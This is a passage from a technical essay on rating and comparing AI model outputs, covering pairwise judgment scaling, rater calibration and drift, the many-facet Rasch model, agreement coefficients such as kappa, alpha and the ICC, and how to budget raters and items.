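Comparisons and ratings can also give different results. On general tasks, the editors were almost evenly split between Thomson and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at 43% to 40%, but rated Thomson's answers much less useful, at 78.2 against 87.5. A few very bad answers could produce this pattern, because a useless answer counts as one loss, just like an answer that is only slightly worse. Suppose ten of a model's 100 answers are useless, and the other 90 are as useful as the rival's but slightly more pleasant to read. If raters prefer the model in 50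 of those 90 pairs, it wins half of all the comparisons, although its average usefulness is ten points lower.

### Thurstone and comparative judgment

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn comparisons into a scale. He assumed that an item's apparent quality varies a little each time someone judges it, following a bell curve around a fixed average. When two items have very different averages, this variation rarely reverses their order. When the averages are close, it often does. The share of judges who prefer A to B therefore indicates how far apart A and B are. If all items vary equally and independently,

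distance from A to B = z(share who prefer A)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 84% of judges prefer A to B, the distance is 1. If 69% prefer B to C, that distance is 0.5. A should then be 1.5 above C, and about 93% of judges should prefer it. If only 70% do, the three items probably don't lie on a single scale. Judges may have compared A with B for tact, for example, and B with C for clarity. The Bradley–Terry formula uses a slightly different curve and gives similar results.

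Schools use this idea and call it comparative judgment. Teachers see two pupils' essays on a screen and choose the better one, without a mark scheme. A computer combines many teachers' choices into a scale, and a few essays with known grades show where the grade boundaries fall on it. A teacher's severity applies to both essays, so it cancels out, as it does whenever a rater compares two items.

The method needs many comparisons. If an essay is compared with n others of similar quality, the standard error of its score is about 2/√n on the Bradley–Terry scale, or 0.5 for 16 comparisons. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, 16 comparisons per essay give a reliability of 1² / (1² + 0.5²), or 0.8. Since each comparison involves two essays, a set of 100 needs 800 comparisons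 to reach that reliability and 1,800 to reach 0.9.

Adaptive comparative judgment is meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed by pairing essays whose current scores are close. If two essays are three points apart, nearly everyone will choose the same one, so the choice provides less than a fifth as much information as a choice between essays with equal scores. Early trials in schools reported reliabilities above 0.9, which is very high for marking essays.

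Critics object that adaptive pairing inflates these figures. If judges chose by tossing a coin, some essays would win their first comparisons by luck, and the computer would then pair them with other lucky essays. An essay that wins two-thirds of its comparisons against opponents with a score of 0 gets a score of about 0.7, but with the same record against opponents that luck has already raised to 1, it gets about 1.7. Lucky essays seldom meet unlucky ones, so few later comparisons can correct the gap between them.

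The usual reliability formula treats this extra spread as real:

reliability = 1 − (standard error² / spread of the estimated scores²)

In the earlier example, the estimated scores should have a spread of about 1.12, which gives the correct reliability of 0.8. If adaptive pairing increases the spread to 2 and the standard error stays at 0.5, the formula gives 0.94, even though the judges are no better. In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a substantial reliability figure even when judges choose at random. A developer can avoid this problem by pairing items at random, or by having a second panel judge the same items separately and correlating the two sets of scores.

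### When explaining a judgment makes it worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students for their opinions of strawberry jams that experts had already rated. According to the video journal JoVE, seven trained panellists had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the experts' ratings and those of students who simply tasted the jams. For students who gave reasons, the correlation was 0.11, according to Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*.

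In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes made all the options seem more alike. A rubric with 20 criteria may likewise cause scores to bunch together, which would give a reward model less to learn from.

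The students' new opinions may have differed from the experts' without being worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) addressed this by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. People seem to base their opinion on whichever reasons come to mind, and these may have had little to do with their original feeling.

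The students in these studies were not trained judges. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) compared people with different amounts of training: 39 novices who rarely drank red wine, 43 intermediates who drank it regularly but had little or no formal training, and 25 experts who worked with wine or had taken several seminars. Everyone tasted a red wine for up to a minute. Half then described it in as much detail as possible, while the rest did a crossword. Both groups then tried to pick out the wine from a set of four.

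Describing the wine made only the intermediates worse at recognising it. Melcher and Schooler argue that the intermediates had a good palate but lacked the words for what they tasted, so a poor description displaced a good memory. Novices perceived little that a description could displace, and experts had an adequate vocabulary. The effect of describing the wine differed significantly between the groups for the first wine, but not when everyone repeated the task with a second.

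Later results are mixed. Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes ran a similar experiment with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers, and found that describing a wine helped both groups to recognise it. But in 2014, when more than 20 laboratories repeated an earlier experiment on faces, people who had described a robber from memory were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him in a line-up. Explaining a judgment can therefore harm it, and the risk is probably greatest for raters who perceive more than they can put into words. A developer who selects raters by blind tests instead of credentials may recruit many such people.

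Even when giving a reason does no harm, the reason may not be what led to the judgment. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, 24 experts remembered wines better than 24 novices did, but their skill at naming smells did not account for the difference. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples before asking them to taste their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, so they often explained a choice they hadn't made.

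### The case for recording reasons

A rater's reason can be useful even if the rater is wrong about why they made the judgment, because the reason is also a claim about the text. If an editor objects that the last line repeats what the scene has shown, a colleague can look at the line and agree or disagree. The editor can also teach a beginner to look for such lines, which they couldn't do with only a score of six. Reasons can help identify bad raters too. For example, someone who keeps praising replies for being "thorough" may be rewarding length.

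A developer can test whether a stated fault matters by removing it. If an editor objects to a story's last line, the developer can delete the line and ask other editors, who haven't seen the objection, which version is better. If 18 out of 20 choose the shorter version, the objection was probably sound. If they split evenly, the first editor either has unusual taste or disliked the story for some other reason. Even a sound reason may be incomplete, and in at least one experiment experts' stated criteria did not help a model to judge.

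It seems sensible to ask raters for the judgment before the reason, and to prevent them from changing the judgment after they explain it. This keeps the explanation from influencing the current judgment, but it may still influence later ones, since a rater who has explained 50 judgments may start looking only for faults that are easy to explain. The developer can check for this by having a random half of the raters give no reasons, then comparing how well the two halves do on items with known answers.

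In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers scored chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support, looking for signs that a reply did the person's thinking for them. They also highlighted the words behind each score and labelled them with a code, such as one for inaccurate validation. This records a reason for the score and shows colleagues where to look, without requiring the reviewer to write an explanation.

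### Calibrating raters step by step

Developers who need scores instead of comparisons have to bring raters to a common scale.

Recording judgments on a common scale begins with a written guideline. Chen, Parker and colleagues cite a review of rating guidelines from major language-technology conferences, which found that 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including vague definitions, unclear scales and missing guidance on borderline cases. Chen, Parker and colleagues recommend having a language model draft the guideline, revising it by hand, and then having a model check the revision for the same flaws before any expert spends time on it.

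The guideline needs anchor examples, which are sample items with agreed scores. Badawi and colleagues had reviewers score how tentative a reply was, with 0 for very direct, 1 for moderately tentative and 2 for highly tentative. Two reviewers can interpret "moderately" differently, but a sample reply scored 1 gives both the same reference for judging new replies. Anchors near the boundaries between scores are especially useful, because raters rarely disagree about extreme cases.

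Raters then do a pilot round, scoring the same items without seeing one another's scores. Chen, Parker and colleagues advise filling this batch with varied and borderline items, since these reveal gaps in the guideline. That seems right for this purpose, although novices who learned to read hip X-rays did better with ordinary examples than with difficult ones. A developer should therefore also check agreement on a normal mix of items.

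The raters then discuss the items on which they differed most. Suppose one gave a reply a 2 for tentativeness because it said "you might consider" four times, and another gave it a 0 because it told the person exactly what to do. They have to decide whether the wording or the content counts, and the developer adds the decision to the guideline. If two raters can't agree, Chen, Parker and colleagues would have a neutral expert, appointed in advance, decide, since otherwise the more persistent rater may win.

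A second round of independent judgments shows whether the discussion worked. It should use new items, because raters may remember what the group decided about the old ones. During the main work, Chen, Parker and colleagues measure agreement again and send back only the disputed items. They recommend this workflow from experience and don't report how much each step raised agreement.

The discussion may also leave the group with shared habits that the guideline doesn't mention. In *SHIJIANBENCH*, a test of AI investment advisers, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated blind pilot rounds until the ratings were stable, then brought in two new annotators to rate 10% of the items, a check that can reveal such habits. If newcomers with only the guideline can reproduce the scores, other people can probably use the scale too.

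### How much one round of calibration helped

Badawi and colleagues report the results of a full calibration exercise. Seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology each gave about 400 scores, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then gave about 400 more. The table shows how often each trainee matched the reference scores, which three senior experts had agreed on.

| Reviewer | Before workshop | After workshop | Change in points |
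|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

The researchers dropped the seventh reviewer and report an average gain of 4.6 points for the other six. Excluding the reviewer who agreed least with the experts is reasonable, but it makes the workshop look more effective than it was, since the average gain for all seven attendees was 3.8 points.

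With 400 scores per round, luck could easily move one reviewer's result by up to six points, so only the fifth and sixth reviewers clearly improved. Some of the gain could also come from easier items or practice, since the two rounds used different items and no comparison group skipped the workshop. More encouragingly, the gap between the best and worst of the six remaining reviewers fell from 12.9 points to 6.7. Calibration sometimes achieves much less, and psychiatrists with a shared rubric have still disagreed badly about chatbot replies.

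Preparation took about a third as long as the main rating work, which took 163 hours. Writing the manual and calibrating the experts took 40 hours, and training the reviewers took 15.

### Checking for drift

A calibrated rater can drift from the common scale through tiredness, boredom or a gradual change of standards. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 small images, mixed with ten attention checks. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate, and passed only six of the checks. Two others, whose accuracy changed more gradually, passed the checks. Simple attention checks can therefore catch someone who has stopped trying but miss a diligent person whose judgment is changing.

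To detect gradual drift, developers can mix items with agreed scores into the work without telling raters which they are. If a rater's scores typically differ from the agreed ones by about a point, developers need roughly 30 such items for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. If one in every 20 items has an agreed score, the rater must judge about 600 items to reach that number. Comparing raters with one another is quicker, but does not reveal drift that the whole panel shares.

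### Separating the rater from the item

Some raters remain harsher or more lenient than others after calibration. After the workshop, Badawi and colleagues' first reviewer scored 0.12 below the experts on average, and the sixth scored 0.11 above them, on scales that mostly ran from 0 to 2. The first reviewer also matched the experts most often, so dropping everyone who scores low or high would exclude good judges. A developer can instead estimate each rater's severity and remove its effect from the scores.

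The many-facet Rasch model does this. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the basic model for school tests in 1960, and Mike Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. For a rubric with several scores, it assumes that

ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = Q − D − S − T

Q is the item's quality, D is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, S is the rater's severity, and T is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. The logarithm puts all four in the same units.

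The simplest case has one criterion and two scores, pass and fail, so D and T can both be set to zero. Suppose there are two judges, Lena, who is lenient, and Hugo, who is harsh. Each story has 100 short passages, and the judges pass a passage if it leaves the reader to infer the characters' feelings. Both judge stories 1 and 2, but only Lena judges story 3 and only Hugo judges story 4.

| Story | Lena passes | Hugo passes | Estimated quality |
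|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 73 | – | 0 |
| 4 | – | 38 | 0.5 |

For story 1, Lena's log-odds of passing a passage are ln(88/12), or about 2, and Hugo's are ln(50/50), or 0. For story 2, they are about 1 and −1. Lena's log-odds are about 2 higher than Hugo's for both stories, even though she passes 38 more passages than he does in story 1 and 46 more in story 2. If their average severity is set to zero, Lena's severity is −1 and Hugo's is 1.

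Adding a rater's severity to the log-odds gives a story's quality. Lena's log-odds for story 3 are 1, so its quality is 1 − 1, or 0. Hugo's for story 4 are about −0.5, so its quality is about −0.5 + 1, or 0.5. Story 4 is better, although it passed only 38 times to story 3's 73.

The calculation depends on the two stories that both raters judged. Without them, Hugo's low figures could mean that he is harsh or that the stories he judged were bad. Not every pair of raters has to share items, as long as a chain of shared items connects them all. If there is no overlap, the developer has to assume that the raters received equally good items on average, which is reasonable only if many items were assigned at random.

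This correction makes it less important for raters to be equally severe. Hugo can stay harsh if he is consistent, and calibration can focus on what the quality is. But the basic model gives each rater a single severity, so if Hugo is harsh only on long stories, or harsher in the afternoon, the model will overcorrect some of his scores and undercorrect others. With enough data, a developer can estimate a separate severity for each kind of story or part of the day.

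Like Dawid and Skene's method, the model can't detect a bias that all the raters share. It also can't correct the scores of someone who gives nearly every item the same mark. Suppose Nora gives a six out of ten to 95 of 100 stories, while the other raters use the whole scale and also average six. Her estimated severity is about zero, so the model leaves her scores almost unchanged. Averaging her scores with another rater's cuts most of the differences between stories in half, so a nine and a three from that rater become 7.5 and 4.5. Stretching her scores to cover the whole scale would mostly magnify a few stray fives and sevens.

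A developer can identify Nora from the narrow spread of her scores, and some extended versions of the model would give those scores less weight, but no calculation can recover distinctions she didn't record. Asking her to compare pairs of stories would show whether she can't perceive the differences or was just reluctant to use the full scale. If she chooses the same stories as the other raters, she can perceive the differences. If she does no better than chance on pairs with known answers, the developer needs another rater.

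## Measuring agreement

Calibrated raters still differ on some items, and a developer needs to know by how much. Statisticians have proposed many agreement coefficients, and the same ratings can show poor agreement on one and excellent agreement on another.

Suppose three editors, Iris, Omar and Petra, score ten chatbot replies for tact without conferring. They give 1 to a tactless reply, 2 to a mixed one and 3 to a tactful one.

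| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Petra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

### Agreement and chance

Iris and Omar gave the same score to seven of the ten replies, so their percent agreement is 70%. Iris and Petra agreed on 60%, and Omar and Petra on 50%.

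Percent agreement gives raters credit for luck. If two raters each call 95% of replies tactful, but pick which ones at random, they will still agree on about 90% (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each score and adding the results. Iris gave 30% ones, 30% twos and 40% threes, and Omar gave 20%, 40% and 40%. Their chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.34. Their observed agreement is 0.70, so their kappa is (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same items into categories that have no order.

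When raters choose between two answers, chance agreement is about 50% if the developer shuffles which answer comes first. An automatic judge that agrees with an expert on 85% of pairs therefore has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.70. Two experts who agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of 0.60.

Ten replies are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% confidence interval for Iris and Omar's kappa runs from 0.1 to nearly 1. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, James (2026) considers it essential to report such intervals.

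### Near misses and larger panels

Cohen's kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as just as bad as a 1 against a 3. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa suits two raters using an ordered scale. One common penalty for disagreement is the squared difference, so scores one point apart get a penalty of 1 and scores two points apart get a penalty of 4. Iris and Omar differ by one point on three replies, for an average penalty of 0.3. If their scores were paired at random, the average would be 1.26. Their weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3 / 1.26, or 0.76. With the unsquared difference as the penalty, it is 0.65.

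Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each reply, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. That share is 1 for the four replies on which all three editors agree and 1/3 for the six on which only two do, so the average is 0.60. For chance agreement, it pools all 30 scores (30% ones, 40% twos and 30% threes) and adds the squares of those proportions, which gives 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. Fleiss's kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.39. It suits unordered categories and requires the same number of ratings for every item, though not from the same people.

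Klaus Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Whoever computes alpha chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, the average disagreement is 0.40 between two editors' scores for the same reply and 1.24 between two scores drawn at random from the 30, so alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 1.24, or 0.68. If any difference counts as a full disagreement, the averages are 0.40 and 0.68, and alpha is only 0.41. If Petra had skipped a reply, Iris's and Omar's scores for it could still count toward alpha.

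*PsyAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents with simulated personalities, uses a coefficient suited to each type of data. It measures agreement on choices between two answers using alpha with unordered categories, and agreement on scores from 1 to 7 using an intraclass correlation.

### The share of variation that comes from the items

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It divides the variation in the scores into a part due to real differences between items, a part due to differences in severity between raters, and a remainder. For a single rater,

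ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

The analyst works out these variances from three mean squares:

1. The mean square for replies is the variance of the ten reply averages, multiplied by the number of editors. Here it is 1.556.
2. The mean square for editors is the variance of the three editors' averages, multiplied by the number of replies. Here it is 0.700.
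3. The mean square for error measures what is left after removing both effects. Here it is 0.144.

The item variance is (1.556 − 0.144) / 3, or 0.470. The rater variance is (0.700 − 0.144) / 10, or 0.056. The remaining variance is 0.144. A single editor's scores therefore have an ICC of 0.470 / 0.670, or 0.70.

A developer who averages the three editors' scores should use the averaged form, which divides the rater variance and the remaining variance by three. The result is 0.470 / (0.470 + 0.019 + 0.048), or 0.88. Researchers call the single-rater form ICC(2,1) and the averaged form ICC(2,k), where k is the number of raters.

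Both forms count a rater's severity as error, which is right when different raters score different items. If the same editors score every item and only the order matters, Petra's harshness is not a problem. The consistency form, ICC(3,1), leaves out rater variance and gives 0.470 / 0.614, or 0.77.

An ICC also depends on how much the items vary. For replies 4 to 7 alone, which are all middling, the single-rater ICC falls from 0.70 to 0.36, although the editors' scores are unchanged. So as a model improves and stops producing its worst replies, the ICC can fall without the raters getting any worse.

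### The prevalence paradox

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several agreement coefficients on made-up data. The table presents three of the paper's cases as if two raters had each sorted 100 replies into tactful and tactless.

| | Mixed replies | Mostly tactful replies | No shared fault |
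|---|---|---|---|
| Both say tactful | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Only the first says tactful | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says tactful | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Both say tactless | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The raters agree on 85 replies in each of the first two columns, but kappa falls from 0.70 in the first to 0.32 in the second. When nearly all replies are tactful, raters would often agree by chance, so there is little room to do better than chance. In the simulations reported in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became noticeable once one category made up more than 60% of the items.

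The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories,

chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the average of the two raters' rates of saying "tactful". For the mostly tactful replies, p is 0.875, so chance agreement is only 0.22 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or 0.81.

Shankar and Bangdiwala see it as an advantage that AC1 stays close to percent agreement when one category dominates. This seems to me a weakness when the developer cares about the rare category. In the last column, each rater labelled five replies tactless, with no overlap, yet AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is −0.05, which better describes their ability to find tactless replies.

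Reporting agreement on each category separately is more informative, as the physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti suggested in 1990. In the mostly tactful column, the first rater called 10 replies tactless and the second called 15, with 5 in common. Their agreement on tactless replies is 2 × 5 / (10 + 15), or 40%. On tactful replies it is 2 × 80 / (90 + 85), or 91%. A developer who wants raters to catch rare faults can also test the raters on a sample with more faults than usual, although the resulting kappa applies only to that sample.

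Oddly, Cohen's kappa can also be higher when raters use the categories at different rates. In two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases, the raters agree 60% of the time. Kappa is 0.17 when both say "yes" to 60% of items, but 0.26 when one says "yes" to 60% and the other to 30%. Fleiss's kappa and alpha largely avoid this because they pool the raters' scores before calculating chance agreement.

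### What a negative alpha means

Alpha is negative when raters' scores for the same item differ more, on average, than scores drawn at random from the whole set. This can have several causes, which require different remedies.

Raters may be using the scale in opposite directions. If Omar had misread the instructions and given 3 to tactless replies and 1 to tactful ones, his alpha with Iris would have fallen from 0.77 to −0.69.

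Two raters may rank items identically but score them at different levels. Suppose one rater gives five replies a 4 and five others a 5, while a second rater gives the same replies 2 and 3. They agree perfectly about which replies are better, but their alpha is −0.52. Correcting for severity would make their scores identical.

Finally, alpha can be low because the items being rated barely differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged what stage chatbots had reached in recognising a user's delusions. Their alpha was 0.76 overall but slightly negative for four models that never got past the lowest stage, even though the raters agreed most about these models. Nearly every score was the same, so a few stray ones were enough to push alpha below zero.

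### Averaging several raters

Errors that raters make independently tend to cancel out when a developer averages their scores. In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the gain:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the single-rater ICC and k is the number of raters. Three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* had a single-rater ICC of 0.269. For their average, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525.

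To find how many raters are needed for a target reliability R, one rearranges the formula:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.80, this gives 0.80 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.20), or 10.9, so the developer needs eleven raters.

| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.90 |

Going from one rater to three adds 0.26, but going from 11 to 25 adds only 0.10.

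In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the Spearman–Brown formula on 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning. They had two new groups of raters score the pairs again, then compared the groups' average scores. Agreement between the groups rose from 0.574 with one rating per pair to 0.940 with 13. The formula predicted this rise closely from only two ratings per pair.

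Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure, which describes the rating process, and the averaged figure, which describes the data a model will learn from. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, so a developer who uses votes has to measure reliability directly, for example by having two panels judge the same items and calculating kappa between their majority verdicts.

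### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long replies, they all give higher scores to the replies it favors, and this is counted in the ICC as a real difference between replies.

Suppose a panel has a single-rater ICC of 0.269, with tact accounting for 0.200 of the variance in ratings and a shared preference for length accounting for 0.069. Length and tact are unrelated, and the remaining 0.731 of the variance is each rater's own error.

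| Raters | Reliability of the average | Share of variance due to tact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 39% |
| 11 | 0.80 | 60% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 74% |

Eleven raters reach the target of 0.80, but only 60% of the variation in their average score comes from tact. Adding similar raters can't raise that share above 74%. To do better, the developer has to remove the bias these raters share, perhaps by matching replies for length or recruiting raters who don't have it.

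The formula also assumes that the new raters are as good as the old ones. If a developer has three psychiatrists and adds eight people who can't perceive the quality, the average may become less reliable. Raters who discuss their scores before recording them also violate the assumption of independence, because one person's mistake can spread to the others.

### Finding out where the error comes from

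A developer can't tell from a low ICC whether to add raters or do something else. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, divides the variance further. If several raters score the same items on several occasions, an analyst can estimate separate variances for items, raters and occasions, and for their interactions. An item–rater interaction means one rater likes a reply more than expected from their usual severity. An item–occasion interaction means all the raters score a reply higher on one day than on another, perhaps because it came after several bad ones.

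For a developer who only needs to rank the items,

reliability = I / (I + IR/r + IO/o + E/(r × o))

where I is the variance between items, IR the item–rater interaction, IO the item–occasion interaction and E everything left over. The number of raters is r and the number of occasions is o. If the exact scores matter, the developer adds the rater variance divided by r to the bottom line, and similar terms for occasions and for the interaction between raters and occasions.

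Suppose a trial gives I = 0.4, IR = 0.1, IO = 0.2 and E = 0.3, and the developer can afford six ratings per reply.

| Plan | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Six raters, once each | 0.60 |
| Three raters, twice each | 0.69 |
| Two raters, three times each | 0.71 |
| Unlimited raters, once each | 0.67 |

Three raters scoring each reply twice are better than any number scoring it once, because only a second occasion reduces the item–occasion error. The Spearman–Brown formula would not show this if the developer had collected ratings on only one occasion, because the item–occasion error would count as a real difference between replies. If the item–rater error were 0.2 and the item–occasion error 0.1, six raters scoring once would tie with two raters scoring three times in this simple model, but the six would do slightly better if the remaining error were shared less evenly.

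In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) applied the theory to ratings of mathematics teaching in American schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks. Even so, on the four aspects of teaching Hardy focused on, lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 9% to 15% of the variance that affects how teachers rank. Raters were one cause of this low share, but the same teacher may also teach better in one lesson than in another. A school judging a teacher would therefore need to sample more lessons as well as use more raters. Likewise, a developer judging a model needs more than one of its answers.

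### More raters or more items

When the aim is to compare two models, what matters is the error in the average difference between them, and not the reliability of each item's score. Suppose raters see both models' answers to a prompt and score how much better one is. The difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt, with a variance of 1. Raters vary in how much they generally favour one model, with a variance of 0.04, and the leftover variance is 2. Then

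error variance = 1 / prompts + 0.04 / raters + 2 / judgments

The standard error is the square root of this. With a budget of 600 judgments, the developer could choose among these plans.

| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One rater judges 600 prompts | 0.21 |
| Six raters all judge the same 100 prompts | 0.14 |
| Twelve raters all judge the same 50 prompts | 0.16 |
| Twelve raters each judge 50 different prompts | 0.09 |

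The last plan is best because it uses many raters and many prompts, but it can't measure agreement, since no two raters see the same prompt. To measure it, a developer would need some overlap, such as a second rater for one prompt in ten.

To find out how many raters are enough to test a model, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated a panel of people and two models, one that answers as the people do and one that is slightly worse. They then looked for the number of items and raters at which a statistical test could detect the difference. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten ratings per item are often too few. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item when they measured how far each model's average score was from the panel's.

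*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examined how to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more raters per item. In every dataset tested, at least one measure could detect the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, usually with more than ten raters per item. But the best division depended on the measure. For comments labelled as toxic or not, a test of whether a model matched the majority vote worked best with 2,500 comments and one rater each. A test of whether it matched the full spread of opinion needed only 1,000 ratings, with 120 raters per comment.

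That second plan covers only about eight comments, which is very few for drawing conclusions about a model. At the same budget, the estimate of the difference was most precise with only five raters per comment. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters are often not enough, but that adding items helps more than adding raters when a developer only wants to know whether a model matches the majority.

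These studies treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to test accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

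The recommended numbers of raters would be expensive if the raters were experts. At $105 an hour and ten minutes per judgment, 25 experts judging 1,000 items would cost about $440,000. The studies also used labels such as toxicity and offensiveness, for which a developer may want to measure the spread of opinion among ordinary people. With a subtle quality, much of the spread comes from people who can't perceive it, and adding more of them would only give a more precise estimate of their errors.

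### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a fixed threshold, most commonly 0.40, 0.67 or 0.80. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called kappas from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. Cicchetti later proposed a scale on which an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

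The 0.67 threshold comes from Krippendorff, who advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues had adopted these limits as a reporting policy for a 1969 study of violence on television, without deriving them from the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

The three editors' scores illustrate how little a cut-off means without the name of the coefficient.

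| Coefficient for the same 30 scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.39 |
| Alpha, any difference counts fully | 0.41 |
| Alpha, squared differences | 0.68 |
| ICC, one editor | 0.70 |
| ICC, one editor, ignoring severity | 0.77 |
| ICC, average of three editors | 0.88 |

A developer could truthfully report agreement as either "fair" or "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Readers can also judge similar values differently. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that one reader may accept a kappa of 0.81 as almost perfect while another hesitates over an alpha of 0.79. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, two clinicians diagnosing the same patients had a kappa of 0.565, which counts as moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would count as substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in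 radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

Accuracy rises gradually with reliability, with no jump at any of these values. If scores follow a bell curve and the raters share no bias, scores with a reliability of 0.40 put two randomly chosen items in the right order about 72% of the time. The figure is about 81% at 0.67 and 85% at 0.80.

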